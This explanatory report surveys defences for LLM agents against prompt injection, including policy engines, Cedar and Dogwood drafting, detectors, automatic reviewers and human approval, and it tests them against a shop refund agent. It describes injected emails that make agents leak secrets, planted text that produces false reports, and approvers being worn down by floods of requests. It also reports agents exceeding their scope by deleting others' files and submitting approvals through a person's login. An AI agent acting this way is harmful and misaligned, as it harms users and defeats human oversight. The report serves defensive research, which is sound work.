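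Dongol instead compares the agent with an imaginary twin that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure if an injection reveals only what the attacker could also have learned from the twin. Suppose an attacker emails the agent "send your calendar", and it does. By this definition nothing has leaked, because the twin would have sent the same calendar in reply to an ordinary meeting request. If the injection also makes the agent send a password-reset code, that is a leak, because no email would make the twin send one.

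Dongol's main result is a proof that a "fence" makes every plan secure in his sense, whatever the email says. The plan is fixed before the agent reads any untrusted text, and at the first untrusted read, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. Isabelle, a program that checks each step of a proof, has verified this result, along with verdicts on 25 small example agents.

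A fence is essentially Schneider's two-state machine, with "reads untrusted text" in place of "reads the file". A monitor that observes only one run can't decide whether an agent is secure in Dongol's sense, because that definition compares several runs. But the monitor can enforce the fence, which has been proved sufficient for security in that sense.

The fence has to withdraw the tools before the agent reads the email. If the agent reads the email and then a secret while it still has the tools, an injected call can send the secret out. Withdrawing the tools after the email but before the secret is still too late, because the agent may already have private data in its memory.

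A fence would stop the shop's agent from replying to an email after reading it. Dongol also examined a less strict rule, under which a person approves each message. If the approval covers "the next email", an injected call can use it to send private data instead. Approving the exact text and recipient prevents this, but an attacker who can measure when each step happens may still learn whether a secret matches the approved text.

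The proof has a narrow scope. It assumes that each injection causes a single tool call and that neither the secrets nor the monitor's answers affect when the model follows the injection. It covers leaks but not other harm, such as an undeserved refund. It also leaves out teams of agents and agents that choose each action as they go, as the shop's agent normally does. An agent whose monitor refuses everything would be perfectly secure by this definition, so Dongol advises checking separately that the agent can still complete its tasks.

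### Signed prompts and a 100% detection rate

*Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) describes a system that extends the platform of MACAW Security, Rajagopalan's company. Each prompt carries a digital signature, a reference to the prompt it came from, the user's original request and a policy. When an agent derives a new prompt from an old one, the new prompt gets only the permissions that the old prompt, the tool and the organisation all allow. The paper proves that permissions can therefore never grow along a chain of prompts. If the shop's support agent passes a refund to a billing agent, the $500 limit still applies, and no email can remove it.

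The system also protects the agent's history. After each step, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint, from the previous hash, the signed request and the result. If someone alters an old entry, the hashes no longer match.

These methods establish where a prompt came from and that nobody has changed the record, but not that an email is honest. The stranger's email arrives through the shop's mailbox in the ordinary way, so the history that contains it is valid. If the agent then asks for Ben's record, it signs that request with its own key, and the request goes through unless the policy limits the agent to the customer on the ticket. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent misuse of legitimate permissions, and they call policy writing its biggest limitation.

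Their abstract nevertheless reports "100% detection with zero false positives". The paper sorts attacks into six categories and gives one representative attack for each, but it doesn't report the number of trials or legitimate requests. If the test consisted of six attacks drawn at random, a perfect score would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 39%, since 0.61^6 is about 5%. But the developers chose the attacks themselves, as in Microsoft's first test of its toolkit, and each category targets a weakness that one of the system's own mechanisms addresses. To detect attacks that rephrase a forbidden request, one of the six categories, the system relies on a model that scores how far an action has drifted from the original request. The authors call this score deterministic, but a model can give the same wrong score every time.

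A small test by Palumbo and colleagues has the same weakness. FORGE stopped all five attempts to steal a top-secret file, while an agent with only a written warning sent the file every time. By the same calculation, five successes are compatible with a miss rate of up to 45%. Their AgentDojo results are much better evidence, partly because they cover 949 attack cases from an outside benchmark and the researchers also reported the ordinary tasks that their rules blocked. Rajagopalan and Rao's paper gives no figure for blocked tasks, so a buyer can't tell from it whether Ann would get her refund.

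## Using language models to write the rules

The shop's agent has only three tools but already needs two refund policies and a rule that compares customer numbers. Someone who knows both the tool and the business must write each rule, and every new tool adds work. For a general assistant, nobody can foresee all the tasks. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) gives the example of deleting an email. Whether that is appropriate depends on the email's contents, the user's goal and whether the address is for work or personal use. A fixed rule on deletion will therefore block some good deletions or allow some bad ones.

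A language model can draft rules much faster than a person. Usually, the model proposes a policy and a deterministic engine applies it to each tool call. Persuasive text from an attacker can't make the engine skip a rule, but the engine enforces a wrong rule just as reliably, so the draft has to match what the company wanted.

### From English to Cedar

In Amazon's AgentCore, an administrator describes in English which tools an agent may call and under what conditions. A model translates the description into Cedar, and software then checks the draft.

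The first check compares the draft with a schema, a formal list of what a policy may refer to. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the gateway generates the schema from its list of MCP tools. The draft fails if the model writes a rule for `RefundCustomer` when the shop's tool is called `PayRefund`, or if the rule uses an argument the tool doesn't have.

The second check, Cedar Analysis, turns the policies into mathematical formulas and looks for logical faults. AWS gives an example of each kind:

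| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Allows nothing | The customer's tier must be Gold and also Platinum |
| Allows everything | The order must be for at least 100 items, or for fewer than 100 |
| Conflict | One policy permits refunds under $100 for Gold customers, and another forbids Gold customers any refund under $500 |

The analysis can also compare two versions of a policy. In another of AWS's examples, a policy refuses bulk discounts on limited-edition products. Someone then edits the policy to refuse the discount only if the order also exceeds 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the extra condition looks stricter. The analysis reports the new version as "more permissive".

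When an administrator adds a policy directly, the analysis covers its interactions with all existing policies, as AWS's *Policy create and update* explains. By default, the gateway rejects a policy if the analysis finds any fault, but AWS offers a setting that ignores the findings. AWS says returning the faults to the model "significantly improves the accuracy" of its drafts, but it doesn't publish how many drafts are correct before or after.

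### Rules about sequences

AWS has extended the drafting tool to Dogwood, its language for rules that depend on earlier calls. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes how the tool splits a document into individual rules and sets aside any that Dogwood can't express. The tool would set aside an instruction to act in the customer's best financial interest. It would also set aside a ban on transfers on bank holidays, because Dogwood has no holiday calendar. Setting a rule aside is safer than producing a policy that looks right but enforces a different rule.

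The rules it does translate can still go wrong. One of AWS's examples is an instruction not to start a transfer unless the caller has verified their identity for that account in the past 15 minutes. The tool turns this into a permit with a condition, which works as long as no other policy permits transfers. If the bank also had a policy permitting any transfer under $1,000, those transfers would go through without verification, because one permit can't restrict another. A forbid with an exception for verified callers would work in both cases.

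A single word can also determine whether a policy enforces its limit. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a $5,000 cap on transfers and an agent that requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. A policy that adds up *responses* allows all three, because no transfer has been completed yet. A policy that adds up *requests* refuses the third, but both are valid Dogwood. InfoQ also reports that Cedar's logical analysis doesn't work on conditions about past events, so these more complicated rules get fewer automatic checks than the simple ones. AWS tells customers to review the drafts, because validation "doesn't confirm that the policy says what its author meant".

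### A second model as critic

A second model can compare the draft with the original text. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses this method to translate an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents into Cedar. Gemini 3 Pro writes the draft. A "hard critic" then checks its syntax, schema and logic, much as AgentCore does. A "soft critic", running on the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, checks whether the rules reflect the meaning of the original. Both critics send the problems they find back to Gemini 3 Pro.

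Mondl and colleagues, who work at the company Sondera, tested the method on a policy of 88 rules for agents that handle medical records. Hong and colleagues had written the policy with GPT-5.2 and coded 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl's team replayed recordings of Hong's agents and counted the runs its own rules would have blocked. It also added rules that Claude Opus 4.7 had copied from the Hong team's software, so the result isn't purely a test of translation from English.

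| Recorded runs in which the agent tried to change a record | Runs | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks, basic tools | 89 | 89 |
| Ordinary tasks, more specific tools | 84 | 79 |
| Ordinary tasks, specific tools and the hand-coded rules | 86 | 85 |
| Attacks, all three set-ups | 99 | 99 |

Mondl and colleagues present these figures as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy than the hand-coded ones. But their rules blocked 253 of the 259 ordinary runs in the table, or 98%. A single rule that refused every change to a record would have blocked all 259.

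The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before changing anything. A recorded agent can't respond to a refusal by asking for confirmation, as a live one could, so the test doesn't show how many tasks a hospital's agent would complete under these rules. The researchers didn't measure this, but they warn that developers may switch off protection that gets in the way too often.

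### Learning rules from harmless and harmful runs

In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a language model drafts rules from tool descriptions, recordings of harmless tasks, and attacks that got through. The descriptions show what each tool can do, the recordings reveal rules that are too strict, and the attacks reveal missing rules.

ActGov applies its rules to a short record of facts about each tool call, and each fact has a fixed set of possible values. One fact might be whether the call sends data out, and another whether the recipient came from the user or from untrusted text. Ordinary software works out most of the facts, and a model classifies some of the rest. The engine always makes the same decision for the same record, but the model can put a wrong fact in the record.

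Because the possible records are finite, a solver can check the policy before deployment. A solver is a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions or proves that none exist. Here it searches for a record that the policy would allow but that breaks a stated safety requirement. If it finds one, the model revises the rules. Zhang and colleagues deploy the policy only when the solver proves that no such record exists. The proof covers only the stated requirements and assumes that the facts in each record are correct.

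The researchers tested ActGov on AgentDojo, the benchmark in which Palumbo's team tested FORGE, and on AgentDyn, whose tasks are longer and depend more on what the agent finds along the way. They compared it with several systems, including one that Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, designed to write a new policy for each task. These are the results for agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

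| Benchmark | Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 87.8% | 83.9% | 6.1% |
| AgentDojo | ActGov | 75.5% | 71.3% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo | Progent | 81.6% | 79.9% | 0.8% |
| AgentDyn | None | 76.7% | 72.9% | 8.6% |
| AgentDyn | ActGov | 60.0% | 51.1% | 0.7% |
| AgentDyn | Progent | 21.7% | 24.3% | 1.4% |

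ActGov stopped nearly all the attacks, but the DeepSeek agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by 12 to 17 percentage points. The drop varied across the four models tested. On AgentDyn, an agent running on Qwen3.6-Flash completed 66.7% of ordinary tasks with or without ActGov.

GPT-5.5 drafted the rules behind these results over ten rounds, with human review. In a separate test on AgentDyn, the researchers used no human reviewers, only five rounds, and less training data. The agent completed 53.3% of ordinary tasks when DeepSeek wrote the rules, but only about 30% when either of two other models did. The attack success rate stayed below 1% throughout, so the weaker rule writers mostly made the rules too strict.

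Zhang and colleagues split the attack cases into a training half and a test half, but the same ordinary task appears in many attack cases, so the rule writer had probably seen most of the ordinary tasks before the test. The agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks when they were unfamiliar. It completed 10.0% on AgentDyn with rules learned on AgentDojo, and 22.4% on AgentDojo with rules learned on AgentDyn. No attacks succeeded in either case. A company that adds new tools to its agent should expect to redraft the rules.

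### "Refund loyal customers quickly"

Suppose the shop's agent may pay refunds under $500, and larger ones wait for a member of staff. The manager types a new instruction into the drafting tool: "Refund loyal customers quickly." She means that customers who have ordered for at least five years shouldn't have to wait for refunds under $1,000. The shop also has a free loyalty scheme, and each customer's sign-in token records whether they have joined. The model drafts this policy:

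```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"PayRefund",
  resource
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("loyalty") &&
  principal.getTag("loyalty") == "member"
};
```

The draft contains no limit on the amount. The older policy still permits refunds under $500, but it can't restrict this one. For orders from the past 90 days, the change has these effects:

| Refund requested | Before | What the manager wants | With the draft |
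|---|---|---|---|
| $60 to Ann, a member | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| $800 to a member who has ordered for ten years | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |
| $800 to a ten-year customer who never joined | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
| $5,000 to a customer who joined yesterday | Refused | Refused | Allowed |

The draft passes the schema check, because the refund tool exists and a policy may refer to the customer's token. It also passes the logical analysis, because it allows some requests but none from non-members. The rule against refunds after 90 days overlaps with the draft but doesn't affect recent orders, so the analysis reports no conflict. A comparison with the old policies would show that the new set is more permissive, as the manager asked.

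A solver can't find the mistake because it can only compare one formal statement with another. "Loyal" could mean five years of orders or membership of the scheme, and each meaning gives a consistent policy. If the manager had also written "never pay $1,000 or more", the solver would find the $5,000 refund, but she would then have supplied the missing fact herself.

A soft critic might flag "loyal" as unclear, but it might just as easily accept the draft, because nothing in the sentence contradicts it. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* recommends avoiding subjective conditions, such as a transfer whose amount is "reasonable", and giving a figure instead. That advice would help here if the manager noticed that her sentence was subjective. She would probably find the mistake faster in the table than in the Cedar code. A solver can help make such a table by finding requests that the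 old and new policies treat differently.

### A new policy for each task

Other systems have the model write a policy when the task arrives, so the rules can fit the task closely. Tsai and Bagdasarian at Google built one called Conseca. Its policy writer receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and any other information the developer has chosen to trust. It returns a list of permitted actions with a reason for each, and ordinary code enforces the list.

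In their example, Alice asks her agent to find unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The policy forbids deleting emails. It permits sending them only from Alice, only to addresses at her workplace, and only with the word "urgent" in the subject line. The last condition is a small mistranslation of her request, because an email with the subject "Server down" may also be urgent, and the agent couldn't reply to it under that subject.

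Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 office tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the agent's model. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed 12.2 with a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and none with one that forbade every change. The researchers also planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Conseca stopped the agent from forwarding them except when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. Because the researchers tried only one attack, the test gives little idea of how Conseca would do against others.

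Progent also starts with a policy based on the user's request, but it lets the model revise the policy as the agent learns more. Suppose a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in Alice's latest email. At first the policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks the user to post a summary of recent messages to Slack, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading emails and posting to Slack.

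A solver then compares the sets of tool calls that the old and new policies allow. If every call in the new set is also in the old one, the change is a narrowing and takes effect automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. Shi and colleagues prove that this check prevents the agent's permissions from growing without approval, even if an attacker's text has fooled the model that writes the policy.

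The proof doesn't guarantee that the original permissions were right. Suppose the approved policy allows Slack messages to anyone, and a forged search result gives the attacker's name as the user's. The model may then narrow the policy to allow messages only to the attacker. The change takes effect automatically, because the old policy already allowed those messages.

Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. In this test, the software approved every policy expansion automatically. Shi and colleagues chose this setting to represent a careless user, but it also removes the guarantee. The 1.0% therefore reflects how well GPT-4o wrote policies, not what the solver added. With the first policy fixed for the whole task, 2.5% of attacks succeeded, and when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion,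 none did. Only 6% of the policy changes were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few to read. AgentDyn would probably require more expansions because its tasks depend more on what the agent finds.

### Fixed policies or fresh ones

The shop can read a fixed policy before using it, test it on old tickets and correct it once. If a model wrote a new policy for each of 1,000 emails a day, nobody would read them all. If 1% were too broad, about ten customers a day could get something the shop never meant to allow. The engine would still give the same decision for the same request and policy, but the model is probabilistic, so it could set different limits on the agent for two identical requests.

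In return, a policy written for each task can be much narrower than a fixed one. A general assistant's fixed policy has to permit sending email because some tasks need it, but a policy written for one task can forbid email when the user only wants a summary. This is an advantage for an assistant with hundreds of possible tasks. The shop's agent has few kinds of task, and they differ mostly in values such as the customer number and the order number. A fixed rule can take those values from the ticket, so the shop gains little from having a model write a new policy each time.

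### What the policy writer must not read

To keep an attacker from influencing the limits, the policy writer must not read anything the attacker can write. That excludes emails, web pages and tool results. It also excludes the agent's summaries of them, because the agent may already be following a planted instruction.

Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that even an email address can be long enough to contain instructions. Their prototype still trusts email addresses and file names, because the policy writer needs them to write precise rules. Tool descriptions from somebody else's MCP server can also contain instructions. All the systems in this section give these descriptions to the policy writer, so a person should review them first.

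In Progent, the model decides whether the policy needs a change without reading the latest tool result, but it reads the result when it writes the change. The guarantee therefore depends on the solver and on whoever approves expansions of the policy. ActGov's drafting instructions let the model use recorded attacks as a reason to remove or restrict permissions, but never to grant them.

Conseca and Progent assume that the user's request is honest. The shop's agent has no trusted user, so its policy writer should receive only the customer number and order from the ticket, and perhaps a complaint the customer selected from a menu.

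The agent still has to read the email, so it can fall for an injection even when the policy writer's input is kept clean. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes how such an agent could get around Conseca by proposing a series of actions that each look harmless but together cause harm. Tsai and Bagdasarian also note that Conseca checks each action without regard to earlier ones.

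A company can limit the damage from a bad draft by writing the most important rules itself. Tsai and Bagdasarian expect developers to combine generated policies with expert-written ones or a user's confirmation for risky actions, such as unlocking a door. In Progent, a model-written policy can't override anything that a fixed policy forbids. Cedar works the same way, so the shop could write one forbid policy against refunds of $1,000 or more and another against opening any record except the one on the ticket. The loyalty policy could still allow a $999 refund to somebody who joined yesterday, but not a $5,000 one, and no draft could let the stranger see Ben's record.

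## Tests of rules, detectors and human approval in combination

The shop could protect its agent with hand-written rules, a prompt-injection detector and a member of staff who approves large refunds. OWASP and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommend layering defences in this way, but most researchers have tested each defence alone. Several 2026 studies of combined defences show that an extra layer can stop an agent from doing its job without making it much safer.

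### Four measures of a defence

Most studies report the attack success rate, but a gateway that refused every tool call would reduce that rate to 0%. A useful test therefore also counts the ordinary tasks the agent completes. It also measures the severity of successful attacks, because a leaked customer list usually does more harm than a false sentence in a report, and the delay, because a customer in a chat window won't wait 15 minutes for an answer.

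Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DefenseComposer*, ran the largest of these tests. They took 13 published defences, arranged them in 65 sets of one to four, and ran each set on AgentDojo. The whole study took 26,222 runs. These are four of the results for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Defences | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Tailored attacks that succeeded | Average time per task |
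|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% | 14–44% | 15 seconds |
| Markers around untrusted text, and a filter that limits the agent's tools | 77.5% | 0.4% | 8% | 23 seconds |
| An action checker and a text cleaner | 50.0% | 0.0% | 11% | 935 seconds |
| Markers, an action checker and two text cleaners | 5.0% | 0.0% | 8% | 11 seconds |

The researchers tailored a separate set of attacks to each combination, and the first row gives the range of results for those attacks without a defence.

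The four-layer agent tied for the best score on the fixed attacks, but it completed only two of 40 ordinary tasks, and it was fast mostly because it failed early. Against tailored attacks, it did no better than the markers and filter. With the markers and filter, the agent completed 31 of the 40 tasks and used 40% fewer tokens than with no defence.

Chen and colleagues also counted the attacked runs in which the agent changed anything, such as a file or a calendar. With the markers and filter, it did so in 47.9% of them. This figure overstates the harm because many of the users' own tasks required a change.

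### How one defence breaks another

The researchers attributed 30 of the four-layer agent's 38 failures to interactions between the defences. Only six matched a failure that one of the defences caused alone. In a related test, an agent had to add text to a file with the ID "3". One defence attached a marker to everything the agent read, including the ID, so the agent asked for a file that didn't exist. In another related test, a defence that rewords the agent's input changed "Congrats" to "Congratulations" in a message that the user wanted sent word for word.

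Engineers can correct some of these faults. When the researchers kept a record of where each piece of cleaned text came from, the four-layer agent's completion rate rose from 5% to 35%, and the fixed attacks still failed. A company that buys a detector from one vendor and an action checker from another should test them together on old tickets before switching them on.

### One judge for every defence

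*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compares fixed rules with text-based defences more directly. Its test environment has 13 tasks and 12 tools, and the same program judges every defence by what the agent did. An attack counts as successful if the agent carries out an action that the user's request didn't authorise.

The results below come from real runs on two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. They exclude the study's simulation, which used a formula in place of the language model. Each model ran 156 attack episodes and 78 ordinary ones with each defence. "Spotlighting" means marking untrusted text. "Task-bound permissions" give the agent only the access its current task needs and restrict where confidential data can go.

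| Defence | 1.5B: attacks that succeeded | 1.5B: ordinary tasks completed | 7B: attacks that succeeded | 7B: ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 50% | 86% | 99% |
| Spotlighting and a detector | 10% | 37% | 0% | 100% |
| List of allowed tools | 42% | 78% | 67% | 99% |
| Simple argument checks | 10% | 73% | 21% | 100% |
| Hardened argument checks | 9% | 68% | 22% | 95% |
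| Task-bound permissions | 1.3% | 71% | 7.7% | 99% |
| Task-bound permissions, spotlighting and a detector | 0% | 44% | 0% | 100% |

With task-bound permissions in place, the two models proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of episodes, but only 1.3% and 7.7% of the attacks took effect. All 14 successful attacks involved the same task. The agent had permission to write a report about a pressure reading, and the planted text led it to write a false one. This is permitted misuse, which a stricter check on the arguments wouldn't have stopped.

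The permissions also helped the smaller model with its ordinary work. Without them, it made unauthorised calls by mistake in 40% of the ordinary episodes. Blocking those calls raised its completion rate from 50% to 71%.

The low attack rates result partly from the test's design, because the task-bound permissions match the judge's list of authorised actions. A company has to write its own list and may get it wrong. *NetInjectBench* (2026) has a similar limitation. Its fixed policy check let through none of 240 attacks on small open models, because the attacks lacked the authorisation data that the check required.

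### Deterministic rules can still be wrong

Aljumaily and colleagues also ran 33 harmful requests through each set of rules without a language model. Some of the requests were the same attack in a different form.

| Rules | Harmful requests admitted, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| List of allowed tools | 27 |
| Simple argument checks | 18 |
| Hardened argument checks | 6 |
| Task-bound permissions | 1 |

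All four sets of rules are deterministic, but the list of allowed tools still gives the wrong answer for 27 of the 33 requests. In the shop, such a list would let the stranger's attack through, because the attack uses only tools the agent needs. A buyer therefore has to ask whether the policy is right and whether the code recognises every form of a forbidden request.

Simple checks admitted three times as many harmful requests as hardened ones, but the two did about equally well in the runs with real models, because the attacks in those runs didn't vary the form of their arguments. A company that tested its simple checks only with standard attacks would therefore have had no reason to improve them.

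### What a detector adds to strict rules

Spotlighting and a detector, without any rules, reduced the share of episodes in which the model proposed the attacker's call to 12% for the smaller model and 0% for the larger one. This contradicts the simulation's assumption that text-based defences weaken with each attempt until every attacker succeeds. Based on the real runs, Aljumaily and colleagues estimate that an attacker with ten attempts would succeed 38% of the time against the smaller model with this defence and never against the larger one. But they wrote none of their attacks to get past the detector, and an attacker who did so might succeed more often.

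When the researchers added both defences to the task-bound permissions, the last few attacks failed too. The completion rate did not measurably fall with the 7B model, but it fell from 71% to 44% with the 1.5B model. The detector was the same model with a different prompt, so the smaller model was probably poor at recognising what was harmless.

Results from a larger, more recent model deserve more weight, and they are less encouraging for detectors. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested a detector called PIGuard with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which resisted over 90% of fixed attacks on its own. PIGuard reduced the success rate of fixed attacks to 0%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%, and adaptive attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time. Chen and colleagues tested their markers and tool filter with the same model. The success rate of fixed attacks fell from 0.8% to zero, and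 the task completion rate fell by 15 percentage points. As models get better at resisting fixed attacks, an extra filter stops fewer of them but can still block as much legitimate work.

### Tests on live systems

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) attacked an OpenClaw agent on a real machine, with working email, chat accounts and a small cryptocurrency wallet. Across five models, including GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, between 10.7% and 29.6% of the 169 attacks succeeded. Attacks through group chats worked every time on every model. The researchers traced this to OpenClaw's ordinary code, which passed messages from anyone in the group to the model as if the user had written them.

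They then added a fixed pattern filter on incoming text and fixed rules that could allow a tool call, block it or send it to a person. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the attack success rate fell from 27.2% to 0%. On a separate set of ordinary tasks, the defence interrupted only nine of 899 tool calls. This is a good result on a realistic system, but seven of the rules were written for the resources in this test. The 0% also depends on counting an attack as stopped when the call went to a person, which assumes that the person would have refused it.

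A more general defence stopped fewer attacks. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, which monitors an agent's requests to the operating system and compares them with the user's task. Argus uses fixed checks for common cases and an analysis of meaning for the rest. When it finds a violation, it stops only the offending process and sends the agent the reason, so the agent can try another way. On the researchers' own benchmark, Argus stopped between 61% and 100% of attacks, depending on which of four recent models ran the agent. The agents kept about 97–98% of their task performance.

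*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Codex works in a sandbox, and a second model reviews any action outside it. In a typical sample of 10,000 actions, the sandbox handled 9,280 and the reviewer received 720. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases and asked the user in the other three. Without the reviewer, a person would have had to answer all 720 requests.

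These figures show that the combination is convenient, but they don't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. In separate tests on artificial cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which the agent overstepped its task, and 99.3% of injected actions such as stealing secrets. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system to provide deterministic guarantees. Even if the reviewer is wrong, the sandbox still limits the other 9,280 actions.

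### Checkers that don't know the rule

An automatic reviewer can also fail because nobody has told it what the user allows. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on requests such as deleting old experiment files. The user hadn't said whose files the agent could delete, and the agent sometimes chose a colleague's. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of the actions that exceeded the permitted scope, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%.

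In 132 of 143 such actions, the agent broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. Switching to a stronger model didn't reliably help. The researchers then added one sentence to each request, for example that the agent could delete only the user's own files. On the same actions, the reviewers now missed 8–26%, and their false alarms fell from 10–42% to 2–3%. When the agents themselves had that sentence from the start, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 tasks.

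This measure reduces both kinds of error, which few others in this field do, and it requires adding only one sentence. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because the researchers took the sentences from the benchmark's answer key and the tests involved no attacker. The reviewers also didn't always treat the rule as binding. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 16 actions as poorly authorised but approved them anyway, usually on the grounds that they would do little damage. A read-only login or a gateway rule would block the actions it covers regardless of the expected damage.

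### How carefully people approve

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often leave users to choose between frequent approval prompts and an automatic reviewer they can't control. Approval alone is a weak boundary because an attacker can make the agent ask repeatedly, and the attack succeeds if a tired or hurried user wrongly approves just one request.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That doesn't prove they are careless, since most requests are harmless and OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99%. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is better evidence of carelessness. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was making the case for its own automatic reviewer, and the exact rates may not apply outside its test environment.

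People examine some requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, perhaps because plans describe what the agent intends to do and commands often don't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that didn't make the effect of the command clear. Experience seems to change how people supervise agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often, but also interrupted the agent more often.

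A record of an approval doesn't show that a person gave it. In a case study at a financial technology start-up, *Who Approved This?* (2026) found 71 changes to the main code for which an agent had submitted the required approval through a person's account. The code-hosting platform recorded these approvals exactly as it would a person's. A company that relies on human approval should therefore make sure the agent can't use the approver's login.

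### Approval behind rules

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people decide better when they set rules in advance, away from the pressure of a task. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, each supervised an imaginary assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. People asked to approve or block each action blocked 60% of those seven, while people who first wrote their own rules on spending, sending, deleting and private data blocked 40%.

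The rule writers chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, rather than "allow" or "never". They approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Some of these were arguably welcome, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and no real money or data was at risk. Still, an "ask" rule only postpones the decision, so a company that wants a firm limit has to write "never".

There seem to be no published tests that combine human approval with strict rules using a real model and real reviewers. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated this combination, using a formula for how often a reviewer makes mistakes. Requiring approval for the most severe actions added nothing, because the task-bound permissions had already blocked them. Approval helped only when the agent also had to ask before milder actions if it had read untrusted text. Attacks by a fully compromised model then succeeded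 in 8.7% of episodes instead of 23.1%, and average harm fell from 0.69 to 0.26 on a ten-point scale. The task completion rate dropped by 0.8 percentage points, and the reviewer received an average of 0.57 requests per ordinary task.

The harm scores depend on which tool the agent used, not on what it wrote, so a false report about an office coffee order scores three points, the same as one about the pressure in a pipeline. A company should set its own scores before using a figure based on harm scores.

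In the same simulation, approval without rules failed completely against a compromised model, which kept submitting requests until the reviewer approved one by mistake. Limiting the agent to one request per episode reduced the rate of severe harm from 100% to 17%. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), which also simulated the approvers, found similar results. Flooding the approvers with requests always worked when there was no limit, and worked 45–60% of the time when there was a limit.

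The shop's staff would get more approval requests than the simulated reviewer did. The shop's agent reads a customer's email at the start of every ticket, so a rule triggered by untrusted text would require approval for every refund and reply. The shop would do better to require approval only for refunds above, say, $200, and to limit the number of requests per ticket. The gateway would enforce both limits, and the staff would have time to look at the photographs.
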